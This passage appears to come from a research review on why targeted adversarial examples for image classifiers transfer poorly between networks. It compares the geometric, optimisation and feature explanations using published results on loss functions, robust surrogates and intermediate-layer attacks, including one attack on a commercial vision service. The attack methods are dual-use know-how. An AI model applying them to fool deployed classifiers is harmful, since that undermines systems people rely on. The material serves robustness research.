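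Nearly orthogonal gradients cannot by themselves explain why targeted examples fail to transfer, since untargeted examples transfer well between the same networks. They also do not explain why untargeted examples transferred much better from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet than the other way round, because the cosine between the two networks' gradients is the same whichever one is the surrogate.

Gradients at the original image also seem to predict transfer only to a limited extent. *FlyHack* (2026) compared models of the fly's visual system with small convolutional networks. Networks of the same size with different random starting weights had a mean gradient cosine of about −0.08, yet half of the attacks transferred between them at a fixed limit on the size of the change to the image. That result is based on only 24 outcomes.

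*The Scissors Effect* (2026) used 500 ImageNet images to study attacks that randomly resize the image before computing the gradient. Resizing made some examples start to transfer and others stop. In all eight pairs of models, agreement between the surrogate's and the victim's gradients at the original image did not predict which examples changed. Measurements taken at each step of the attack did separate them.

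Averaging over all pixels can also hide useful agreement. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that the cosine counts every pixel, although classifiers trained to resist attacks are nearly insensitive to many of them. Two such classifiers may be sensitive in the same places even if their full gradients are not closely aligned.

### What the explanation predicts

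If the geometric explanation is right, the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer should be small for tasks with few labels and large for tasks with many. Targeted examples that fail to produce the chosen label should often still cause an error. Moving an example further in the same direction should help it leave the victim model's region for the true label, but should not reliably bring it into the region for the chosen label. This last prediction fits the finding that larger changes did not improve targeted success.

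The logit loss succeeds more often than standard losses with the same surrogate and victim. This counts against a strict version of the explanation, in which the two models' regions for the chosen label hardly overlap, because then no attack on a single surrogate could do much better. In a weaker version, the regions overlap but a standard attack rarely ends in the overlap. A better loss could then help, but the geometry alone does not explain which loss would help or why the regions overlap in some places and not others.

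*Everywhere Attack* (2025) proposes a more specific reason for the mismatch, which is that different models rely on different parts of the image for evidence of the chosen label. The paper's attack places evidence for the label in every part, and this raised targeted transfer. That result is consistent with the geometric explanation but does not follow from it.

The geometric explanation predicts that attacking several surrogates at once will help, because a point they all give the chosen label is more likely to lie in the victim's region for that label too. Rival explanations make the same prediction. If models rely on different features of an image, an attack on several of them has to use features they share. If they rely on different parts of the image, the attack has to cover more of those parts. We therefore cannot use the success of ensembles to choose between these explanations.

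## The optimisation explanation, vanishing gradients and too few iterations

The geometric explanation doesn't establish how much of the failure is due to the attack itself. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ran attacks for more iterations and replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss. With both changes and only one surrogate, a second network gave the chosen label to as many as 72.5% of images.

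### More iterations and random resizing

Most earlier studies of targeted transfer ran the attack for 20 iterations or fewer, as was usual for untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues ran it for up to 300. They used 1,000 images that came with assigned target labels, and let the attack change each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels, in steps of 2. They used each of four networks with different designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3) as the surrogate for attacks on the other three.

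They also added three techniques from work on untargeted attacks:

- Momentum adds each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones, and the attack steps by the sign of the total.
- Translation smooths the gradient with a fixed filter, which approximates averaging over slightly shifted copies of the image.
- Random resizing changes the size of the image and pads its borders before the attacker computes the gradient, with new random values at each iteration.

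Translation and resizing are meant to prevent overfitting, in which a perturbation depends on details peculiar to the surrogate. A perturbation that has to work at many sizes and positions cannot depend on exactly how the surrogate's filters line up with the pixels. With the cross-entropy loss, random resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or translation alone made little difference, and combining all three worked best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that resizing works better than translation because its settings keep changing, and that momentum steadies the attack but does not direct it more accurately towards the target label.

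Liu and colleagues ran 100 iterations in their 2017 experiment, so stopping after 20 cannot explain their low transfer rates. However, their attack did not use random resizing.

The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for seven of the twelve pairs of networks, with all three techniques switched on.

| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy, 20 iterations | Cross-entropy, 300 | Logit loss, 20 | Logit loss, 300 |
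|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 43.7 |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 13.2 |
| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
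| Average of all twelve pairs | 6.1 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 22.7 |

Running more iterations and switching to the logit loss help much more together than separately. Running cross-entropy for longer raises the average transfer success rate from 6.1% to 9.9%, and switching to the logit loss at 20 iterations raises it to 8.3%. Doing both raises it to 22.7%, with most of that gain in the first 100 iterations. Both losses succeed on the surrogate almost every time, so success there doesn't predict the difference in transfer.

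The strongest earlier methods trained a separate image generator for each target label. In a comparison with ten target labels, attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded 79.6% of the time with one of these methods and 75.9% of the time with the logit loss, which requires no training.

In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) found that, with a fixed step size, the transfer of untargeted attacks rose with the number of iterations and then levelled off. Many researchers had expected the opposite and kept attacks short because they believed that extra iterations overfit the surrogate. Transfer may have risen partly because longer attacks made larger changes overall. This effect probably matters less in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, where a pixel value can reach the limit after eight steps in one direction.

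Some methods do not benefit from more iterations. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that the standard momentum attack and two others that accumulate gradients gained nothing from running longer, and warns that too many iterations can reduce transfer.

### How the cross-entropy gradient fades

Zhao and colleagues explain the advantage of the logit loss by the size of its gradient. In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for the target label $t$ is

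$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -1 + p_t$$

As the attack succeeds on the surrogate, $p_t$ approaches 1 and the derivative approaches zero. The logit loss is $-z_t$, so its derivative is always $-1$. The second column of the table shows how much the target's logit must exceed the other label's logit if there are only two labels.

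| Target's probability | Lead over the other logit | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy derivative | Logit loss derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | −1 |

*Logit Margin Matters* tracked this lead, which it calls the logit margin, across 50 adversarial examples made on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin grew quickly until it reached about 10, after which the target's logit and the competing classes' logits fell together. Under the logit loss, the margin kept growing. A bigger margin doesn't change the surrogate's prediction, but it may carry the image past a victim model's decision boundary if that boundary lies further out.

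### What a sign step discards

There is a gap in this argument. The attack steps by the sign of the gradient, and for any positive number $c$,

$$\mathrm{sign}(c\,g) = \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

A gradient that has shrunk by a factor of 10,000 still moves each pixel value by the full 2 levels. Zhang and colleagues say that only the gradient's direction matters in attacks of this kind, not its scale. Shrinking gradients alone therefore cannot explain why cross-entropy does worse on a single surrogate.

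The two losses do differ in direction. The full cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i \neq t} q_i \nabla_x z_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to 1. A sign step discards the vanishing factor $1-p_t$, leaving the gradient of the target's logit minus a weighted average of the other logits' gradients. The logit loss keeps only the gradient of the target's logit.

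Suppose the surrogate gives an altered dog photograph a probability of 0.99 for "bus", 0.009 for "wolf" and 0.001 for "dog". The weights are then 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "dog". Suppose brightening one pixel raises the "bus" logit by 1 small unit and the "wolf" logit by 2, and leaves "dog" unchanged. The bracket is $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, so a step using cross-entropy darkens the pixel, while a step using the logit loss brightens it. Darkening the pixel lowers the "bus" logit in order to lower the "wolf" logit more, but "wolf" may not be the label that competes with "bus" on the victim.

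Carlini and Wagner's loss is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. Without a cap on the margin, its derivative does not vanish, but minimising it also lowers the highest competing logit. If vanishing gradients were the whole problem, this loss should perform as well as the logit loss. Zhao and colleagues found it consistently worse, with or without a cap, and an earlier version of their paper reports an average shortfall of 20% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They suggest that suppressing other labels is unnecessary and interferes with raising the target's logit.

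The size of the gradient can still matter through momentum, because the attack adds gradients together before taking the sign. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "noise curing" for what happens when early gradients dominate the total and later steps hardly change direction. Its algorithm adds the raw gradients without decay. If $1-p_t$ falls from 0.5 to 0.0001 and nothing else changes, 5,000 late gradients are needed to cancel one early gradient. Zhao and colleagues give a momentum formula that scales every gradient to the same total size before adding it, which would remove this effect. Li and colleagues found that successive steps became very similar even with this scaling, though their average covered only ten images.

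Rounding is another possible cause. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that computers round a gradient below about $10^{-8}$ to zero in single precision. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, so the image stops changing. But at a margin of 10, a rival's probability is still about $e^{-10}$, or 0.000045, so rounding probably does not stop a typical attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies smaller rounding errors in the same gradients and proposes a scaling factor to limit them.

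Vanishing gradients may have done more harm in the 2017 experiment, which used Adam instead of sign steps. With its usual settings, Adam divides each gradient by a long-running average of past gradient sizes. If a pixel's gradient is 1 for ten iterations and 0.001 for the next ninety, its step at iteration 100 is about 0.3% of the size of its first step.

But the gradient of the untargeted loss that Liu and colleagues minimised, $-\log(1-p_y)$, also shrinks. Its derivative with respect to the true label's logit is $p_y$, which approaches zero as the attack succeeds, yet those examples transferred well. A shrinking gradient mainly hinders an attack that must keep improving long after it has fooled the surrogate.

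### Poincaré distance and its critics

Li and colleagues had proposed a different remedy before the logit loss. They scale the surrogate's logits so that their absolute values add up to 1, which gives a vector $u$, and compare it with a vector $v$ that has almost 1 for the target label and 0 elsewhere. The loss is the Poincaré distance between them, a measure from hyperbolic geometry:

$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

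This distance changes more steeply near the edge of the unit ball, where $v$ lies, so the gradient grows as the attack approaches the target label. Li and colleagues add a triplet loss, which penalises an image unless its logits are closer in angle to the target label than to the true label by a set margin. They tested the method on ensembles, with 20 iterations. Combined with random resizing, it raised average success on the held-out model from 29.1% to 38.0%.

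Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they used it with a single surrogate. After 300 iterations, it did better than cross-entropy when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (54.7% against 42.6%) but worse in the other direction (14.7% against 19.4%). Its average over the twelve model pairs was 10.8%, less than half the average for the logit loss.

They argue that the growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots the best point. This argument has the same weakness as the vanishing-gradient one, because a sign step has a fixed size regardless of the gradient's size. A growing gradient could only affect the step's direction, by giving recent gradients more weight in the momentum total. In the May 2021 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues instead suggested that settings tuned for an easier test did not suit a harder one.

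*Logit Margin Matters* found that the margin stops growing under this loss too, only slightly later than under cross-entropy. A likely reason is that doubling every logit doubles the margin but leaves $u$ unchanged, so it does not lower the loss.

### Calibrating the logits

*Logit Margin Matters* keeps cross-entropy but divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, which evens out the weights $q_i$. If one rival's logit is 5 higher than another's, ordinary cross-entropy gives it 148 times the weight ($e^5$). With $T = 5$, the ratio is only 2.7. At very high temperatures, all the rivals have nearly equal weight. Zhang and colleagues observed that a network's logits add up to nearly zero, so the equal-weight average of the rivals' gradients is close to $-\nabla_x z_t / 999$ on ImageNet. The gradient of the loss then points in almost the same direction as the gradient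 of the logit loss.

The success rates, in per cent after 300 iterations, follow this pattern:

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $T = 0.5$ | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ (standard) | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 5$ | 77.8 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 10$ | 77.0 | 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 20$ | 74.3 | 13.8 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 13.9 |

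With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a moderate temperature beats the logit loss, so pushing down the rival classes' logits to some degree seems to help. With VGG-16, almost any such push hurts. Raising the temperature also makes the gradient vanish later, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its size. The comparison with Carlini and Wagner's loss is better evidence that direction matters.

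Because the best temperature depends on the surrogate, *Logit Margin Matters* also tests a version that needs no tuning, which divides the logits by the current gap between the top two. After this division, the top two logits always differ by 1, so even when the target leads, its probability cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. This version transferred the target label 76.5% of the time from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

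A third version ignores the size of the logits and maximises the cosine between the surrogate's final features and its weights for the target label. Combining this with $T = 5$ raised the rate for the same pair to 82.4%, but used alone on VGG-16 it failed almost completely. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, replaces the choice of temperature with a normalisation based on the Gaussian distribution. This normalisation also beats the logit loss.

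### Whether to push other labels down

Researchers disagree about how an attack should treat labels other than its target. In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found that the victim model often still predicts the true label. They altered a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, so that ResNet-50 would label it "church". ResNet-50's probability for "bulbul" fell from 0.96 to zero, but the victim, Inception-v3, still gave that label a probability of 0.87.

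Their attack subtracts the true label's logit from the objective, with a weight of 0.2. For the last quarter of its 200 iterations, it also pushes down ten other labels that the surrogate ranks highly. Some of these resemble the target, so pushing them down could weaken the target too. To avoid this, the attack uses only the part of their gradient that is perpendicular to the main gradient. Compared with the logit loss, this raised the success rate from 42.6% to 48.1% for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, but only from 61.9% to 63.5% for transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

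*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) gives a related reason for adding the true label to the loss, which is that the true label's logit can rise along with the target's unless the loss penalises it. These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues if what matters is which rival label the loss penalises. The photograph contains real evidence for the true label, so that label is likely to be a strong rival on any victim model, while the surrogate's second-ranked label may be a quirk of that network.

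Newer attacks develop both ideas. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient* (2025) applies opposing untargeted gradients during the attack, so the targeted perturbation has to withstand them. It also moves the example away from the regions of other labels, and reports a 16.1% improvement over earlier attacks that use competing gradients. For aerial and satellite images, *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) combines the logit loss with a penalty on fine-grained noise, and still cites the vanishing gradient as its reason for avoiding cross-entropy.

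*RaPA* (2025) suggests that overfitting persists even with a good loss. It finds that existing transfer attacks rely heavily on a tiny subset of the surrogate's parameters. Its attack randomly switches off some parameters at every step, so the perturbation cannot depend on just a few. An attack that overfits less can also make better use of extra computing time. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, going from 300 to 500 iterations and from one to five gradient computations per iteration raised RaPA's average success by 15.9%.

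### How much of the gap closes

Two pairs of networks appear in both Liu and colleagues' 2017 experiment and that of Zhao and colleagues. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, targeted success rose from 1% to 62.7%. The untargeted rate in 2017 was 79%, so the newer attack closed about four-fifths of the original gap between targeted and untargeted success. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, targeted success rose from 2% to 11.2%. The 2017 untargeted rate was 83%, so the newer attack closed only about a ninth of that gap.

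These comparisons are rough because the newer study allowed smaller changes to the images, which makes its gains more impressive, but did not use hand-picked distant targets. Some of the same techniques would improve untargeted attacks, so the present gap is probably wider than in these figures.

Changing the loss accounts for only part of the gain. In transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, cross-entropy with random resizing and 300 iterations already reached 30.4%, and the logit loss roughly doubled that.

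High rates also depend on a large perturbation budget. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with ten target labels, attacks using the logit loss succeeded 74.6% of the time from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at a perturbation limit of 16 levels, 48.5% at 8 and 12.6% at 4. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that the usual test, with one surrogate and a limit of 16, can overestimate how well an attack transfers, because the choice of surrogate alone can produce high rates. Rates also fell in Zhao and colleagues' harder tests. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that targeted attacks have limited effect on defended models.

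Even with the logit loss and 300 iterations, the success rate across the twelve pairs ranged from 0.9% (VGG-16 to Inception-v3) to 72.5%. The loss, perturbation budget and number of iterations were the same for every pair, so most of that range must come from differences between the networks.

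## The feature explanation, what models of different design have in common

A classifier scores a label by adding up evidence from many features, which are patterns it has learned to detect in images. According to the feature explanation, a targeted example transfers when the attack adds features of the target label that the victim also uses, rather than features peculiar to the surrogate. An untargeted attack is easier because it only has to weaken the evidence for the true label, or outweigh it with evidence for any other label.

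### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with two labels, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

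It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ that the perturbation budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose a classifier separates dogs from cats using ear shape, with an average agreement of 0.8, and a faint fur texture, with an average agreement of 0.6. If an attacker can shift the ear-shape score by at most 0.1, the agreement stays at 0.7 or above, so ear shape is robust. If the attacker can shift the texture score by 1.5, its agreement can fall to −0.9, so the texture is non-robust because it can be made to indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier learns to use both features.

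A tiny change to each pixel value can shift a feature a long way if the feature depends on many of them. Suppose a feature is an equally weighted sum of $n$ independent pixel values, each with variance 1. The feature also has variance 1 if each weight is $1/\sqrt{n}$. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction then shifts the feature by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a feature that depends on 100 values moves by 0.1, but one that depends on all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph moves by 3.9. Real pixel values are not independent, but weak evidence spread over the whole image is still easy to reverse.

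Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain real features of the target label by building a training set that looks wrongly labelled. They chose a random label for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network gave it that label, and recorded that label as correct. A new network trained only on these images correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test images, compared with about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of one class received the same new label, so their visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

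Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on the harder set. Adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50 transferred more often to the designs that learned more from this set. We would expect this if transfer depends on shared non-robust features, but a correlation across five designs is limited evidence.

### Surrogates trained to withstand tiny changes

Adversarial training replaces the training images with perturbed versions that raise the loss as much as possible within a set limit. This discourages a network from using features that such changes can reverse. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ResNet-50 surrogates trained with limits of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Each limit applies to the length of the whole change, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.1 corresponds to an RMSD of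 only about 0.07 brightness levels, and a limit of 1 to about 0.7 levels.

They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with random targets. They used the full attack of Zhao and colleagues, with 300 iterations and a budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for six of the ten victims, under the logit loss and cross-entropy (CE). Each column heading gives the surrogate's training limit, where 0 means ordinary training.

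| Victim | Logit, 0 | Logit, 0.1 | Logit, 1 | CE, 0 | CE, 0.1 | CE, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 58.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 40.5 | 78.8 | 69.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 | 6.8 | 41.1 | 56.9 |
| Vision transformer | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 19.9 |
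| Average of all ten | 35.0 | 62.5 | 52.2 | 10.3 | 43.9 | 53.9 |

With the logit loss, a training limit of 0.1 raised average success from 35.0% to 62.5%. The proportional gain was greatest for the vision transformer and CLIP, the two victims least like the surrogate. Against the convolutional victims, success with the logit loss peaked at a limit of about 0.1 and fell at higher limits. Not all the transformers followed this pattern, and CLIP was more vulnerable at a limit of 1 than at 0.1.

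Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary victims use. An attack on that surrogate isn't optimized to change those features, so it loses much of its effect on the victim.

They checked this by comparing the networks' internal responses. They altered 990 photographs so that the surrogate's penultimate layer, the last before the logits, responded to each as it did to an unrelated photograph. They repeated this with ten different unrelated photographs, then measured how similarly the victim's penultimate layer responded to the altered and unrelated photographs. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity between the two responses was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a surrogate trained at a limit of 0.1, and 0.33 with one trained at a limit of 5. For EfficientNet-B4, the averages were 0.09, 0.24 and 0.07. Ordinary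 networks therefore seem to share few features with one another, while a slightly robust network shares some with every victim tested.

If this is right, very robust surrogates should work better against robust victims. Springer and colleagues found that examples made on an ordinary surrogate did not transfer to victims trained with a limit of 3, but that more robust surrogates were substantially more successful. *RobustBlack* (2024), which studies extremely robust models, reports that robust surrogates make attacks less effective when the victim is not robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measured which parts of the input each classifier is sensitive to. Robust classifiers had similar sensitivities even when their designs differed, while other pairs had almost no similarity, and transfer followed the same pattern. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes this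 to adversarial training, which shifts a network towards object-level features and away from local textures and background.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation of the same rise and fall, based on two properties of the surrogate rather than on features. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, meaning that its gradient changes more slowly as the image changes, which helps transfer. But it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to the victim's, which harms transfer. The benefit exceeds the harm only when the training limit is small. Both explanations fit the success rates. The comparison of internal responses is more direct evidence for shared features, although similar gradients could also produce similar responses.

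### Pushing intermediate layers towards the target

Attacks can also aim at features directly. In 2020, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, trained small classifiers on the intermediate layers of a surrogate. For a given layer $\ell$ and label $t$, the small classifier estimates the probability $q_\ell$ that the layer's output $h_\ell$ came from an image of $t$. With $K$ chosen layers, the attack maximises

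$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell}\left[q_\ell\big(t \mid h_\ell(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\lVert h_\ell(x+\delta)-h_\ell(x)\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell(x)\rVert}\right] + \gamma \log p_t(x+\delta)$$

The first term makes each layer's output resemble that of the target class. The second moves that output away from its original value, with $\eta$ setting the strength. The last term is ordinary cross-entropy at the surrogate's output, weighted by $\gamma$. The attack optimizes these terms by changing only the image's pixels.

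The table gives targeted success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 10 iterations. Each figure is an average over 75,000 attacks.

| What the attack optimises | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only, with momentum | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| One intermediate layer | 19.4 | 13.6 | 7.1 |
| Five intermediate layers | 38.6 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
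| Five intermediate layers and output | 57.9 | 43.5 | 22.9 |

These gains are relative to a weak baseline. Zhao and colleagues did better on the first two pairs with the logit loss and more iterations, without using intermediate layers. The measurements inside the victim are better evidence of the cause. The output-only attack strongly affected the last few layers of the surrogate but barely affected any layer of the victim. The attack on intermediate layers made many layers of both networks respond more as they would to the target class.

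Inkawhich and colleagues also compared their attack on one surrogate with an ordinary attack on up to five, using the same settings, and theirs did better in almost all cases. The ensemble attack usually improved most when a network from the victim's own family was added, such as VGG-19 when the victim was VGG-16. This fits the idea that related designs learn more of the same features.

Adversarial examples can transfer between models that share no training images. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a surrogate and a victim on separate photographs, with 15 broad labels each, ten of them shared. The full attack succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% when the surrogate was trained on the same data as the victim.

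In a later study, *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues removed the shared labels too. They attacked labels that the surrogate did not have by using a related label as a proxy. To find proxies, they ran photographs from the surrogate's classes through the victim and recorded its predictions. If the victim often labelled lizards as snakes, for example, the attacker could aim for "lizard" on the surrogate to get "snake" on the victim. The study used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as surrogates. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over six victims.

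| Label wanted on the victim | Proxy on the surrogates | Output-only attack | Intermediate-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (either of two breed groups) | Spaniel | 13.8 | 69.2 |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1 | 32.0 |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Surrogates with no "snake" label cannot have a region for it, so the transfer must come from something lizards and snakes share. This counts against any version of the geometric explanation in which regions line up only because both networks learned the same label. It does not rule out the weaker version, since the surrogates' "lizard" region may overlap with the victim's "snake" region.

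Victim models often labelled photographs of boats as large vehicles, but adding the surrogates' boat features to an image rarely led them to give that label. A perturbation may contain only some of the features present in a real photograph of a boat, and perhaps not the ones that the victim associates with vehicles.

Success also depended on the starting image. The attack that used "lizard" to obtain "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey photographs but only 32% of clothing photographs. The method also worked between large models with different tasks. Using ImageNet's "mountain tent" as a proxy made scene classifiers predict "campsite" 59.5% of the time, though using "geyser" to obtain "hot spring" succeeded only 6.6% of the time.

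### Placing the target in many regions

*Everywhere Attack* illustrates how networks rely on different parts of an image to recognize the same target, using a perturbation made on VGG-16 for the target "marmoset", a small monkey. Attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a label's score, showed that VGG-16 relied on one area for the marmoset label. Three victim models relied on other areas, and the example failed on all of them.

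The attack divides the image into a grid of 16 blocks. At each iteration, it randomly picks nine blocks and makes a separate image from each, filling the rest of the frame with the dataset's average colour. It then computes the targeted loss on these nine images and the whole image together. Each block therefore has to provide evidence for the target on its own.

With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the loss, the scheme raised the share of the victim's attention area covered by the surrogate's from 0.38 to 0.65 for ResNet-50 and from 0.25 to 0.50 for Inception-v3. The next table shows how the scheme affects targeted success, in per cent, with the logit loss and random targets after 200 iterations. Each average covers four victims, including Swin, a vision transformer.

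| Surrogate | Average without the scheme | Average with it | Swin without it | Swin with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 49.7 | 13.4 | 28.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 38.5 | 10.5 | 23.8 |
| VGG-16 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

The scheme also helps when the surrogate is slightly robust. With a ResNet-50 trained to a limit of 0.01, it raised the average from 46.0% to 55.9%, so different locations seem to cause some failures that better features do not fix. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, combining the scheme with the strongest attack raised the success rate on 100 images from 26% to 47%. An attack counted as successful if the target appeared anywhere among the labels the service returned.

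Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, because each iteration processes ten images instead of one. A comparison at equal computation would show how much of the improvement comes from placing the target in several regions.

### Resemblance and a test that separates the explanations

Perturbations that transfer well often look like their target. *Everywhere Attack* started from a plain grey image and used a slightly robust surrogate to create patterns that could be added to any photograph. The pattern for "chickadee" contained one large bird with the ordinary logit loss and at least four small ones with the everywhere scheme. Perturbations made on larger ensembles also look more like the target.

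These pictures support the feature explanation but do not show what causes transfer. A stronger attack might make the target more visible and also transfer better for some other reason. Visibility also depends on the surrogate, since robust networks tend to produce perturbations that people can recognise. A perturbation with no visible resemblance to the target could still contain non-robust features that other networks use.

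Retraining is a better test. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations designed not to transfer. They followed a method that Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2019, making the surrogate predict the target while a group of similarly trained networks still predicted the true label. The table compares these perturbations with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10.

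| Measurement | Ordinary targeted examples | Examples designed not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts the target | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Surrogate still predicts it after random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes | 95.1% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy of a new network trained on such examples, on unaltered images | 62.0% | 11.3% |

Both kinds of example fool the surrogate, but a new network learns about the target classes only from the ordinary ones. The feature explanation predicts this difference, while the geometric and optimisation explanations do not, because neither requires a perturbation to contain information about real images of the target. The second row also suggests that random resizing helps transfer partly by removing perturbations that do not correspond to features in the data.

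The experiment does not fully explain failures between networks of different design. Its non-transferring examples were designed not to transfer to networks with the same design as the surrogate. Crawford and colleagues found that only 0.2% of ordinary targeted examples at a limit of 8/255 left the output of such networks almost unchanged. Yet targeted examples on ImageNet often fail to transfer between designs at twice that limit. Many of these failures may therefore involve real features of the data that the surrogate's design uses and the victim's does not.

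In a sharper experiment, researchers would make targeted ImageNet examples on one surrogate and sort them by whether a victim of another design predicts the target. The two groups would need the same mix of targets and the same logit margins on the surrogate, so that neither easy targets nor a stronger attack could explain the result. The researchers would then train new networks of the victim's design on each group and test them on unaltered photographs. If the feature explanation is right, the networks trained on the examples that transferred should be more accurate. If only the position of the regions or the progress of the optimisation mattered, both sets of networks should be about equally accurate.

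The three explanations are compatible. Features determine a network's decision regions, and the optimisation determines whether an attack reaches a place where two networks' regions overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) connects features to geometry by representing each feature as a direction $v_i$ inside the network. If a second network has the same arrangement of features but rotated, so that $v_i' = Qv_i$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, then

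$$v_i' \cdot (v_k' - v_j') = v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j)$$

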